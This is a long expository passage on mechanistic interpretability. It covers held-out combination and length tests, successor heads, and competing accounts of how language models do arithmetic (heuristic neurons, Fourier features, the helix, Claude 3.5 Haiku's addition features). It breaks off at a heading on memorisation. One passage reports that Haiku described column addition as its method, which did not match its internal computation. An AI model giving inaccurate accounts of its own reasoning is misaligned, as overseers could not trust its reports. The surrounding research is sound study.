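Gray's other experiment is closer to the tests on held-out combinations that researchers use for language models. It uses seven operations that act on the binary digits of whole numbers from 0 to 63. XOR, for example, gives a 1 wherever two digits differ, and OR gives a 1 wherever at least one of them is 1. The network sees five numbers and has to work out which two operations link the first four. Given 13, 10, 18, 23 and 8, it should find that (13 XOR 10) OR 18 = 23. It then has to write out 13 XOR 10 = 7, apply the second operation to that result and the fifth number to get 7 OR 8 = 15, and name both operations.

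Seven operations make 49 ordered pairs. Gray trained an encoder–decoder transformer with about 180,000 weights on 48 of them, using about 3,000 examples of each, and tested it on the remaining pair. He did this three times for each of the 49 pairs. When the held-out pair was XOR followed by OR, the network got 73.2% of the test examples right, while a nearest-neighbour method got 0%.

That was the best of the 49 results. The average was 41.8% and the worst was 9.2%. The networks got between 88% and 94% right on pairs they had trained on. A kernel method averaged 4.3% and never exceeded 18.2%. The networks therefore did much better than these smoothed tables on every pair, but much worse on new pairs than on training pairs.

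The nearest-neighbour score is easy to beat because no training example has the held-out pair as its answer, so a method that copies whole answers can never produce it. Gray's "Learned Tables" comparison is more revealing. It estimates a separate table for each operation from the training examples, then tries every pair of tables until one fits. On the seven pairs for which Gray lists its results, it scored between 99.2% and 100%. The hold-out can therefore rule out a table of pairs, but a network that combines seven small tables in the right order would pass easily.

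In the network tested on XOR followed by OR, ablating one attention head reduced accuracy on the held-out pair from 69% to 47%, but accuracy on the familiar pairs fell by only 1.7 percentage points. The familiar pairs seem to depend on this head much less, perhaps because the network has partly memorised them. Testing only on familiar pairs would have given little sign that the head matters.

### Greater length

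Longer inputs are a demanding test because the number of possible inputs grows so fast with length that no table could hold them all. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports that a transformer trained only on expressions with one and two levels of brackets got perfect results on expressions with up to 30. The transformer applies the same layer repeatedly, and each pass removes one level. It counts brackets to find the deepest complete parts of the expression, uses attention to gather the symbols in each part, and replaces the part with its value. In arithmetic modulo 10, the first pass turns ((2 + 3) \* 4) into (5 \* 4) and the second turns that into 0. The network stops when no brackets remain.

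Ito and colleagues trained this design from random weights on modular arithmetic, true-or-false logic, and operations on short lists, such as taking the maximum. They ran the training ten times per task. All ten runs converged on arithmetic, and nine converged on each of the other two tasks. The trained networks solved every problem at depths from 3 to 30, with 100 problems per depth and inputs of up to 41,389 tokens. The arithmetic network has 924 weights.

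This is clearly an algorithm, but like column addition it contains a lookup table. The MLP layer supplies the value of each innermost part of the expression, and with two digits and one of two operations there are only 110 possible cases if order doesn't matter. A longer expression gives the layer more of these cases but no new ones, so the length test can't show whether the layer follows a rule. Testing a component requires inputs that are new to that component as well as to the network.

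The result also depends on a design made for the task. Ito and colleagues built in the bracket counting and the all-or-nothing choices. The inputs must be fully bracketed, and the method doesn't directly handle long addition with carries. More standard transformers that also reuse one layer did badly on the same problems. One of them got every arithmetic problem right at depth 2 but only 10% at depth 3, no better than guessing.

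### One attention head in several domains

Researchers can also test a component across domains in pretrained language models. In *Successor Heads* (2023), Gould, Ong and colleagues describe attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", "January" into "February" and "1" into "2". They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion weights, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2.

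To isolate a head, they computed its direct effect on the output for a token t:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E\, t)$$

The matrix W_E turns the token into a vector, and MLP₀ is the first MLP layer. W_OV gives what the head writes if it attends only to that token, and W_U converts the result into logits. The calculation leaves out all other layers. Reading the next token from MLP₀'s output without the head gave the right successor less than 1% of the time, so the head does the incrementing.

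The researchers used eight sequences, including numbers up to 200, number words, days, months and letters. A head passes the test for a token if it gives that token's successor a higher logit than any other member of the same sequence. It counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of all the tokens.

Roman numerals were not among the eight sequences, so they could serve as a new domain. The best heads in all the Pythia models tested scored highly on them, while the original Llama 7B did poorly. But the Pile, the text collection on which the Pythia models trained, includes lists numbered (i) and (ii), so the heads could have learned these pairs one by one. Researchers can treat an input as held out from a pretrained model only if they have checked that it is absent from the training data.

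The sequences share features inside the model, which is better evidence for a shared operation. In Pythia-1.4B, Gould and colleagues found ten features, one for each final digit. The feature for 2 is present in "2", "32", "second", "twelve" and "February". A probe trained only on the numbers from 0 to 500 gave the right final digit for 94 of 102 tokens from other sequences.

Editing these features also changed what the head did. Subtracting the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and adding the feature for 7 made the head promote "eighth". We would not expect this if the head used a table with a separate entry for each word. When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for numbers from 20 to 29 and 53% for months. They usually failed when the new digit was smaller, because the head favours larger numbers in general, and they didn't work for days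 or letters.

The head therefore seems to apply one mechanism to several sequences and something else, possibly stored pairs, to the rest. Even the shared mechanism could be a ten-entry table that maps each final digit to the next. The head also performs other tasks, such as completing acronyms. In a sample of ordinary text, incrementing accounted for about 38% of the head's improvement to prediction. A test on ordered sequences can show how the head increments, but it can't classify everything the head does.

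### Two early tests of whole models

Much of the argument about lookup in language models goes back to two papers from 2023 that tested whole models. *Faith and Fate*, by Dziri and colleagues, studied problems with many dependent steps. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the finding as a systematic fall in performance as the chain of steps grows. Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers solve such problems by matching parts of them to pieces seen in training. *Reasoning or Reciting?*, by Wu and colleagues, tested models on counterfactual tasks, which are familiar tasks with their usual assumptions changed.

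Later models still have related weaknesses. Balter (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, gave models the same multiplications as digits, words, images and sound. The models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, but their accuracy on the products fell substantially as the numbers got longer and had fewer zeros. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on the consequences of hypothetical changes to the world, and all were far from perfect. Its questions are open-ended and require long chains of cause and effect, so it differs from the 2023 test in more than the models used.

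None of these results identifies a mechanism inside the models. Even a general algorithm would become less accurate on longer problems if it made occasional errors. If each step is right 99% of the time, a chain of 50 steps is right only about 60% of the time.

### When an algorithm fails the test

A component can apply its rule correctly and still appear to fail because an earlier layer gave it the wrong input. For example, the Roman numerals I, V and X are also letters. Without context, the early layers can't tell the numeral V from the 22nd letter, and when Gould and colleagues extracted a number from the model's vector for V, they got 22. A head that incremented perfectly might then go from V to W, which would look like a failure of the head to anyone who hadn't checked its input. A probe that read final digits got V, X and three of the seven days wrong, so the poor results for days may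 also reflect how the earlier layers encode them.

Balter's reading check serves the same purpose for a whole model. *Composition Collapse* (2026) applies a similar filter to questions that combine several facts. It scores the model's answer only if the model has retrieved each fact correctly. In one set of these questions, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct retrieved every fact needed for 36 questions but still got 32 of them wrong. Missing facts can't explain those failures, though the sample is small.

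A wrong answer can also come from a step after the component being tested. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a small model that scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication. For 983 × 43, it wrote out all six partial products correctly, from 900 × 40 = 36,000 down to 3 × 3 = 9, but gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. The format required it to add all the terms in one step. The score measures only the final answer, so it can't show whether the parts of the model that produced the partial products worked.

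An algorithm may also work only within a certain range. Friedman and colleagues studied transformers that match brackets. The models handled new patterns almost perfectly but lost accuracy when brackets were nested more than ten levels deep. Their attention appeared to follow a general procedure, in which one layer computes how deeply each bracket is nested and the next attends to the latest unmatched bracket at the current depth. Accuracy on deeper nesting rose slightly when the researchers made the second layer attend to a single position, so part of the error came from spreading attention over several positions, which the procedure doesn't require.

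A researcher can distinguish a lookup table from a rule with a limited range by testing new combinations at lengths seen in training. The table fails on these, while the rule fails only beyond some length or depth. In Ito and colleagues' comparison, the transformers whose accuracy collapsed at depth 3 had done well on held-out problems at depth 2, so they probably weren't just looking up training problems. They could have learned either a rule for shallow expressions or a set of heuristics.

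### When heuristics pass the test

A bag of heuristics can also pass a test on new combinations. On a random set of held-out sums, heuristics like those in Llama3-8B may give the same answer as the rule for addition almost every time.

A better test set contains cases where a heuristic and the general algorithm give different answers. In Gray's row of cells, for example, relying on similarity fails because all the closest patterns lead to the wrong answer. To test for other heuristics, a researcher has to know or guess what they are, build a baseline from them, and test the network on cases where that baseline fails. The baseline can be more capable than nearest neighbours, as Gray's combination of small tables shows. Success rules out the heuristics in the baseline, but the network may be using others that nobody thought of.

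### Activations the component never normally receives

When researchers can't write a prompt that gives a component the input they want, they can construct the activation instead, though a working component can fail on a constructed activation. Gould and colleagues learned to split a token's vector into a part for its position in a sequence and a part for the sequence itself. They combined the position of "VII" with the sequence of number words, and the resulting vector decoded correctly as "seven". This worked for all the Roman numerals they tried except I, V and X, which are ambiguous.

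The successor head gave the right result for only 12.5% of these constructed vectors, compared with 90% for held-out combinations from the original sequences. Many of the wrong answers were the correct next number in the wrong form, such as "fourth" instead of "4". The constructed vectors seem to have carried extra information that changed the form of the answer.

The opposite error is harder to notice. A patched activation may produce the expected answer through a part of the network that ordinary inputs never activate. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, which is sometimes harmful and sometimes not. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) is meant to detect the harmful cases by flagging patched activations that are far from normal ones and noticeably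 change the output. But patching a component that the network normally uses to produce the answer will also noticeably change the output, so the effect on the output can't distinguish the two cases.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how well such checks work by adding hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion weights. The pathways do nothing on any benchmark prompt and become active only when an intervention produces unusual activations. The researchers could tell which interventions had succeeded because of the pathways by switching the pathways off.

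Each check's score is how often it ranks an intervention that succeeds through a hidden pathway as more suspicious than one that succeeds genuinely, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance from the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46. The misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones, so a small distance does not show that an intervention is genuine.

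Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen kept each neuron in the later layers within its range from ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway drove individual neurons outside their usual range. It scored between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

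In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. The share was about 30% on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, but the method used there searches for any direction that will change the answer while avoiding those most likely to carry the real signal. Copying activations from a real prompt is therefore probably safer than searching for or constructing them. Liu and Chen's test often misses unusual combinations of ordinary activity, so the low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia don't cover them.

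### Simplified components that fail where the original works

Researchers often simplify a component before interpreting it, which can change the result of a test on new inputs. In the bracket-matching transformers, Friedman and colleagues simplified the vectors that the second attention layer compares to set its attention weights. They ran the network on 1,000 training sequences, found the directions that accounted for most of these vectors, and discarded the rest. With only four directions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often made different predictions.

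Someone who studied only the simplified version would underestimate how general the layer's learned solution is. But on deeply nested brackets, forcing attention onto a single position makes the network look slightly more general than it is.

This probably happens because this kind of simplification keeps whatever varies most in the sample, and a feature that matters for unfamiliar inputs may vary little in familiar ones. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. With only its two main directions of variation, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to identify the hard one better than chance.

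Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger code-completion models, which they trained on Java functions with up to three levels of brackets and tested on deeper functions and other programming languages. The gaps varied with the kind of prediction, and the researchers suggest that they are largest where the model must use one particular feature precisely, as an algorithm does. Losing a few directions does less harm where many local clues contribute to the answer. A simplified component may therefore be least reliable where researchers most want to know whether it runs an algorithm, so it needs the same held-out tests as the original.

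## Reading the rule of each neuron: arithmetic in language models

A test on new inputs can show that a component generalises without showing what rule it follows. A more direct way to find a single neuron's rule is to record how strongly it fires on every input in the domain and read from its value vector which answers it promotes. Few domains are small enough for this, but arithmetic on numbers up to a few hundred is. Some models give each of these numbers its own token, so only the two operands vary in a problem and the answer is a single token.

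Nikankin and colleagues applied the method to four language models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They concluded that the models combine many heuristics rather than memorising sums or running an algorithm. Other researchers found something much more like an algorithm in two of the same models, and most of the evidence fits both accounts.

### From a whole model to 3,200 neurons

Llama3-8B reads "226 − 68 =" as four tokens. To find the components that produce 158, Nikankin and colleagues patched in activations from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", one MLP layer or attention head at a time. Their score for the effect of each patch simplifies to

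$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{p_0}{p_1} + \frac{q_1}{q_0}\right) - 1$$

Here p is the model's probability of the original answer (158), q is its probability of the other problem's answer (38), and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the patch. The score is 0 if a patch changes neither probability. If a patch cuts the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03, its score is ½(2 + 3) − 1 = 1.5. The researchers averaged the scores over 100 problems per operation, using only problems that the model answered correctly.

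In Llama3-8B, the first MLP layer adds features to each number separately. One of its neurons fires for numbers that end in 8, such as 68, and another for numbers above 100, such as 226. A few attention heads then copy this information to the final position. Three of these heads are used for all four operations. One copies the first number, one the operator and one the second number. From layer 16 onwards, the MLP layers process the combined information. A linear probe that chooses among 1,000 possible answers succeeds only at the final position, and only from layer 16 onwards. The circuit's reported faithfulness for arithmetic is 0.96. Multiplication was the hardest operation to isolate, needing 20 attention heads to reach 0.90, while the other three needed six.

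The researchers then patched single neurons at the final position and found that 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to keep faithfulness high. This came to 3,200 neurons over the 16 layers. They treated each operation separately because, on average, two operations shared only 54% of their combined set of neurons.

### Matching each neuron to a rule

For each of these neurons, Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activation over all pairs of numbers from 0 to 300. In the plot for the neuron that promotes results between 150 and 180, the active region is a diagonal band, because the pairs with a given difference lie on a diagonal line. After looking at many such plots, they defined five kinds of heuristic:

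- **Range:** one of the numbers or the result lies in an interval.
- **Modulo:** one of the numbers or the result leaves a given remainder, as when a result is divisible by 8.
- **Pattern:** one of the numbers or the result has certain digits in certain places, such as a 6 in the tens place.
- **Identical operands:** both numbers are the same. In subtraction, a neuron of this kind promotes 0.
- **Multi-result:** in division only, the neuron promotes a few unrelated results, such as 4, 5 and 7.

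A program then matched neurons to rules. For each candidate rule, it compared the k problems that satisfy the rule with the k problems on which the neuron was most active. If the two lists overlapped by at least 60%, the neuron was matched to the rule. For rules about the result, the program first multiplied the neuron's activation by the logit that its value vector gives to the correct answer, so a neuron that fires on the right problems but promotes the wrong numbers would not match. For rules about a single operand, it used the activation alone, because those neurons often pass information to later layers instead of promoting an answer. The program found at least one rule for 91% of the 3,200 neurons.

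The 60% threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. With numbers from 0 to 300, there are 45,451 subtractions whose result isn't negative. The result is between 150 and 180 in 4,216 of these, so a neuron with random preferences would agree with that rule on about 9% of the list, and 60% is convincing. But the first number is even in 22,801 of the 45,451 subtractions, so a random neuron would agree with that rule on about 50% of the list, and a slight preference for even numbers is enough to pass. The program also tried many rules on each neuron, and only one had to match. The 91% shows that most of the important neurons have a recognisable pattern, but a label such as "even" doesn't mean that the neuron follows the rule closely. It would help to know how many unimportant neurons pass the same test.

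### Removing the neurons that share a rule

The labels describe when a neuron fires, and ablation tests whether the model's answers depend on that neuron. Nikankin and colleagues zeroed the activations of all the neurons in one heuristic at a time, then measured accuracy on 100 problems that fit the heuristic and 100 that don't. On the problems that fit, accuracy dropped by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. On the others, it generally dropped less.

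If each neuron stored the answers to particular problems, removing it should make the model fail on those problems and leave its accuracy on the rest unchanged. If all the neurons carried out one inseparable computation, accuracy should fall equally on both groups. The result lies between these predictions, as we would expect if the model used a bag of heuristics. The researchers say the drop wasn't larger because some neurons fail to fire on problems that their rule covers, and because other heuristics still contribute to the answer when one is removed.

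Their second ablation removed several heuristics together. For each problem, the researchers used the numbers and the result to work out which rules applied. They predicted that the answer would depend on the neurons that best matched those rules, and removed them without measuring which neurons mattered on that problem. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced accuracy far less, and both Llama models showed a similar contrast.

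The comparison with random neurons is weaker than it looks, though. A neuron labelled "result between 150 and 180" is likely to be very active on 226 − 68, because it was given that label for being active on such problems. A random neuron from the same layer may be barely active, so setting it to zero would change little whatever mechanism the model uses. A stricter control would set to zero neurons that are equally active on the problem but have no label that fits it.

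### Wrong answers, and earlier stages of training

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average. If the model worked like a table with gaps, it should instead fail on problems that few heuristics cover. The wrongly answered problems did have slightly less total support for the right answer, after weighting each neuron by its activation and by the logit it gives that answer. The researchers conclude that the heuristics fail by promoting the right answer too weakly. This rules out simple gaps in coverage but doesn't explain much more, since a wrong answer already implies that the right one had too low a logit.

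Nikankin and colleagues also looked for an earlier mechanism that the heuristics might have replaced, as general rules replace memorised answers in grokking. In saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from training steps 23,000 to 143,000, the final heuristics appeared gradually. At each stage, the neurons that would survive to the end accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristics contributed. Removing the neurons matched to a problem also destroyed accuracy at every stage. In their online summary, they say this makes another, algorithm-based mechanism unlikely. The analysis starts at the first copy that was good at arithmetic, so it doesn't cover how the model first acquired the skill.

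### Numbers as waves

A few months earlier, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) had described addition differently in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, to 99.74% accuracy on sums of numbers up to 260, then examined how each layer changed the logits of all the possible answers. On "Put together 15 and 93", some layers raised the logits of every number close to 108. Others raised the logits of every number that leaves the same remainder as 108 when divided by a particular number, such as all the even numbers when dividing by 2.

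A pattern that repeats along the number line is a sum of waves, so the researchers split each layer's output into waves of different periods. The strongest fast waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The slow waves covered the whole range of answers and gave only the approximate size. The researchers then filtered out either the slow or the fast waves and measured the model's accuracy on sums it had not trained on:

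| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLP layers only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The MLP layers therefore seem to supply most of the information about the answer's approximate size, and the attention layers most of the information about its remainder. The model's errors are consistent with this. Without slow waves in the MLP layers, the model was typically wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Without fast waves in the attention layers, it was wrong by less than 6.

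The model gets its waves from training on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random weights, it developed no strong fast waves and reached only 94.4% accuracy. GPT-2-small, trained the same way, reached 54%, but it reached 100% when they gave it the pretrained model's number vectors and kept them fixed. They ran the filtering tests only on the fine-tuned model. For GPT-J and Phi-2, which they prompted with a few examples instead of fine-tuning, the evidence is that the same kinds of waves are present and that most wrong answers (93% and 73%) are off by a multiple of 10.

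### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied models without fine-tuning: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They propose that the vector for a number a has roughly the form

$$h(a) = C\,B(a), \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]$$

B(a) is a list of nine numbers, and the matrix C turns it into a vector of the model's usual length. With a single period T, the points would form a helix, going once around a circle for every T steps along a line. Here there are four periods, so the points go around four circles as they move along the same line.

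These quantities make addition easy. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 0.6 of a turn and 59 is at 0.9. These add up to 1.5 turns, which ends at 0.5, the position of every number that ends in 5. On the circle with period 100, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn add up to 0.95, the position of both 95 and 195. The linear part, which tracks the size of the number, distinguishes 95 from 195. Apart from the linear part, this is the Clock method that small networks can use for modular addition.

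To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on a sum and replaced the first number's vector with the one the helix formula predicts for a different number. They then measured how much this raised the logit of the correct answer for the new number. The new number's real vector raised it by 8.34, and the helix vector raised it by 7.21. Using only the nine directions in which the real vectors vary most raised it by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, so the formula is not so flexible that it would fit any data.

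The helix doesn't capture everything the model represents about a number. It did worse than the nine main directions on integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5, and solving equations such as x − 36 = 0.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced how GPT-J computes a + b. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the final position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. The model needed only about 1% of the neurons to get 80% of the problems right. When they replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves in a, b and a + b, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values.

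Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model combines the two angles using the usual trigonometric identities, but they couldn't isolate this computation. They inferred the Clock from good evidence about its inputs and outputs. The helix for a + b also had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses modified algorithms, partly because the Llama3-8B neurons that Nikankin and colleagues published look different from those in GPT-J.

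### One neuron under two descriptions

Suppose a neuron fires when the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues would call it a modulo heuristic. But for whole numbers,

$$[a \text{ is even}] = \frac{1 + \cos(\pi a)}{2}$$

where the bracket on the left is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The right side is a constant plus a wave of period 2, so the same neuron is also a Fourier component. One of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues show fires when the numbers leave remainder 2 on division by 5. For one of the numbers, that rule is

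$$[a \equiv 2 \ (\mathrm{mod}\ 5)] = \frac{1}{5}\left[1 + 2\cos\frac{2\pi (a-2)}{5} + 2\cos\frac{4\pi (a-2)}{5}\right]$$

which contains waves of periods 5 and 2.5, both among those that Zhou and colleagues found. For modulo rules, then, the two descriptions are mathematically the same.

The other kinds of heuristic are harder to describe as waves. A range rule is a single bump, which slow waves and a threshold could produce. One digit-pattern neuron for addition most strongly promotes numbers such as 63, 164, 363 and 464, so its pattern nearly repeats every 100. But a neuron for results divisible by 8 has a period of 8, which the helix lacks, and a neuron that promotes 4, 5 and 7 has no obvious description as a wave. Nikankin and colleagues therefore consider Fourier features only part of the mechanism.

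The ablations don't decide between the accounts either. Removing the neurons that fire on even numbers also removes the positive half of a wave of period 2, which should hurt problems with even numbers more than problems with odd numbers. The fact that the neurons' votes add up to an answer doesn't decide between them, because *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes small trained networks that add by majority vote among waves, and calls this an algorithm.

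The typical mistakes fit both accounts as well. When GPT-J gave a wrong number in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, the number was 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28% of the time. A model that computes the last digit precisely but the overall size only roughly would make these mistakes, whether it uses separate heuristics or the circles and line of a helix. A model using column addition might also be 10 too low if it failed to carry, but these errors were no more common on sums that require a carry.

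Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of problems. Nikankin and colleagues gave GPT-J bare addition problems with numbers up to 300, and it answered 23% correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers up to 99 and added an instruction to output only a number, and the same model answered 80.5% correctly. Both groups traced circuits on correctly answered problems, but Nikankin and colleagues took theirs from a task the model mostly fails.

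### An experiment that could separate them

The accounts differ on what happens between the cases seen in training. A model that adds angles uses one operation for every pair of positions on the circle, but a model with a separate rule for each pattern should have no basis for answering when a pattern is one it never learned.

An experimenter could train a model on addition but leave out every sum in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, while keeping both digits in other sums. A model that adds angles should still answer 95 to 36 + 59. A model with a separate rule for each pair of last digits should get roughly the right size but the wrong last digit. The second model might still fill this small gap by interpolating between 5 + 9 and 7 + 9, so leaving out a block of neighbouring digit pairs would be safer. Zhou and colleagues' version of GPT-2-small would suit this experiment, since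 it starts with wave-like number vectors but has to learn addition from examples. The random split in their experiments is an easier test, because nearly every pair of last digits occurs many times in the training sums.

An experimenter who can't change a model's training data could instead move a number's vector along one of the circles. Moving the vector for 36 by half a step on the circle of period 10 puts it between 36 and 37 on that circle. If the model adds angles, the angle of the sum should move by the same half step, whatever the other number is. If it uses separate rules, some neurons should switch abruptly and others shouldn't respond. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a circle of period 100 without the numbers that end in 3, and those numbers then fell about where they should. This shows that the positions are continuous, but not that the addition is. The half-step test could also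 fail because the model never normally receives such a vector.

### Later work on Llama

Two studies from 2026 add neuron-level evidence, one for each side. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds 28 neurons in layer 18 of a Llama model that matter for addition. Setting them to zero cut accuracy from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in that layer to zero cut it only to 86%, mostly through errors on sums of two large numbers. The 28 neurons fall into groups, each of which fires with a certain period and writes its output to directions with the same period. The wave account predicts this match, but a collection of unrelated rules would not have to show it. The 28 also include nearly all the neurons that the model needs for adding months, weekdays or hours, so they serve more than one kind of problem.

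Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) applied the method of Nikankin and colleagues to three Llama-3 models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion weights in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* They posed each problem as a formula, a word problem and a line of Python code. For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer, then compared the rankings. Agreement was greatest when they kept the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined as they added more, so the formats appear to share a small core of neurons. The shared neurons also tended to follow the same kind of heuristic in all three formats.

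If the model stored each problem as text, it would be hard to explain why the formats share neurons. The sharing doesn't show whether the model uses heuristics or an algorithm, because either could work across all three formats. The labels also come from the same program, with the same 60% threshold.

Naganna and colleagues tested problems that a model solves in one format but not in another. When they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, the model gave the right answer in over 97% of cases for addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from wrong activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. But these neurons write the answer at the final position, so copying their activations may simply copy the answer, which would work equally well whether the model used a table, a bag of heuristics or an algorithm. The result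 does suggest that the failure happened before or within those neurons, and not in whatever turns their output into a token.

A model may use more than one mechanism even for simple arithmetic. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Large Language Models* reports that Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, uses substantially different computations on closely related types of two-number problems. This suggests that the model doesn't have one general method, though it could be switching between several algorithms.

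### Reusing a table in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They took features from an auxiliary network similar to a sparse autoencoder and plotted each feature's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The model computes the answer along two parallel routes. The rough route uses a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The precise route uses a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two routes give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

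This method doesn't need a feature that carries a 1. Because the last digit is exact, the rough route only has to be accurate to within 5. A larger error would make the answer wrong by a multiple of 10, which is the kind of mistake GPT-J makes. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described ordinary column addition with a carry, which doesn't match what the researchers found inside it.

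The feature for 6 and 9 is a table entry, but it can also be described as adding 0.6 of a turn and 0.9 of a turn on a circle of period 10. Haiku's table of digit sums and the Clock therefore give the same result for this step. They differ in how many separate parts they need, since a table of digit pairs has 100 entries, or 55 if order doesn't matter.

Anthropic's researchers also found this entry active in text that contains no written sum. In a list of astronomical observations, one observation begins at minute 6, the earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicts that this one ends at minute 45. Another example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature is active just before the model predicts the final 5 of the year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the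 prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from the table.

This is strong evidence that the model doesn't store whole problems. It apparently detects that a text requires addition, finds the two numbers, and then looks up their last digits in the same table it uses for plain sums. The model can also use the result as an intermediate step. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 by default, but they also feed into the multiplication that gives 27. The lookup is part of a procedure that works in many contexts, much as remembered digit sums are part of column addition.

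The procedure is general across the contexts it covers, but it may not extend to longer numbers. The rough route also seems to consist of table-like entries, such as "near 36 plus near 60". Column addition needs no new entries for longer numbers, but a table of approximate sizes would need either more entries or a way to reuse existing ones. The traces of two-digit sums don't show which of these the model does.

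### Is everything a bag of heuristics?

Some researchers think that heuristics explain much more than arithmetic. One of their main examples is OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, which reportedly uses many separate heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues find this less surprising than their own result. A legal move in Othello has to trap a line of the opponent's pieces, and the 64-square board has a limited number of lines, so enough narrow rules could cover every case. In arithmetic, by contrast, no heuristic is likely to work for every result.

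The general form of the heuristics hypothesis holds that everything a network computes comes from many simple functions, learned from the training data, whose outputs feed into one another. Its supporters hope that people could understand each function separately, so that interpreting a network would mean listing the functions and their connections. Critics object that the hypothesis fits any computation, because one can break even a perfect algorithm into simple functions by using enough of them. A computer is made of logic gates that are each easy to understand, but a list of the gates wouldn't show what program it was running.

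Both sides cite how well GPT-4, a model from 2023, decodes text in which every letter has been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model was unusually good at shifts of 13, by far the most common online, which suggests a skill specific to that case. But it also did better on small shifts than on large ones, as it would if it moved letters one step at a time and sometimes made mistakes. A defender of the hypothesis replied that the model might have heuristics that turn a into b and b into c, with a limited ability to chain them. That would be a small lookup table inside a procedure that applies it repeatedly, so the two sides may disagree here mainly about what to call the mechanism.

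The hypothesis would be easier to test if it limited what counts as a heuristic. One critic suggested requiring that each heuristic depend on fewer than five others and pass on no more than 30 bits of information. A network that no one could break down into such heuristics would count as evidence against the hypothesis.

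## Finding the layers and neurons that hold memorised examples

Even when a task has no known formula like the one for modular addition, researchers can plant examples that a network can only learn by memorising them, then look for the parts of the network that those examples depend on. In image classifiers, they usually plant these examples by giving wrong labels to a random share of the training images. If a photograph of a frog was labelled "truck" in training and the network classifies it as a truck, the network must have stored something about that photograph.

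Studies from around 2021 concluded that the early layers of image classifiers learn general features and the last few layers memorise. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). They mislabelled 10% of the training images and trained networks of three designs, two convolutional and one transformer.

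### Comparing, rewinding and retraining layers

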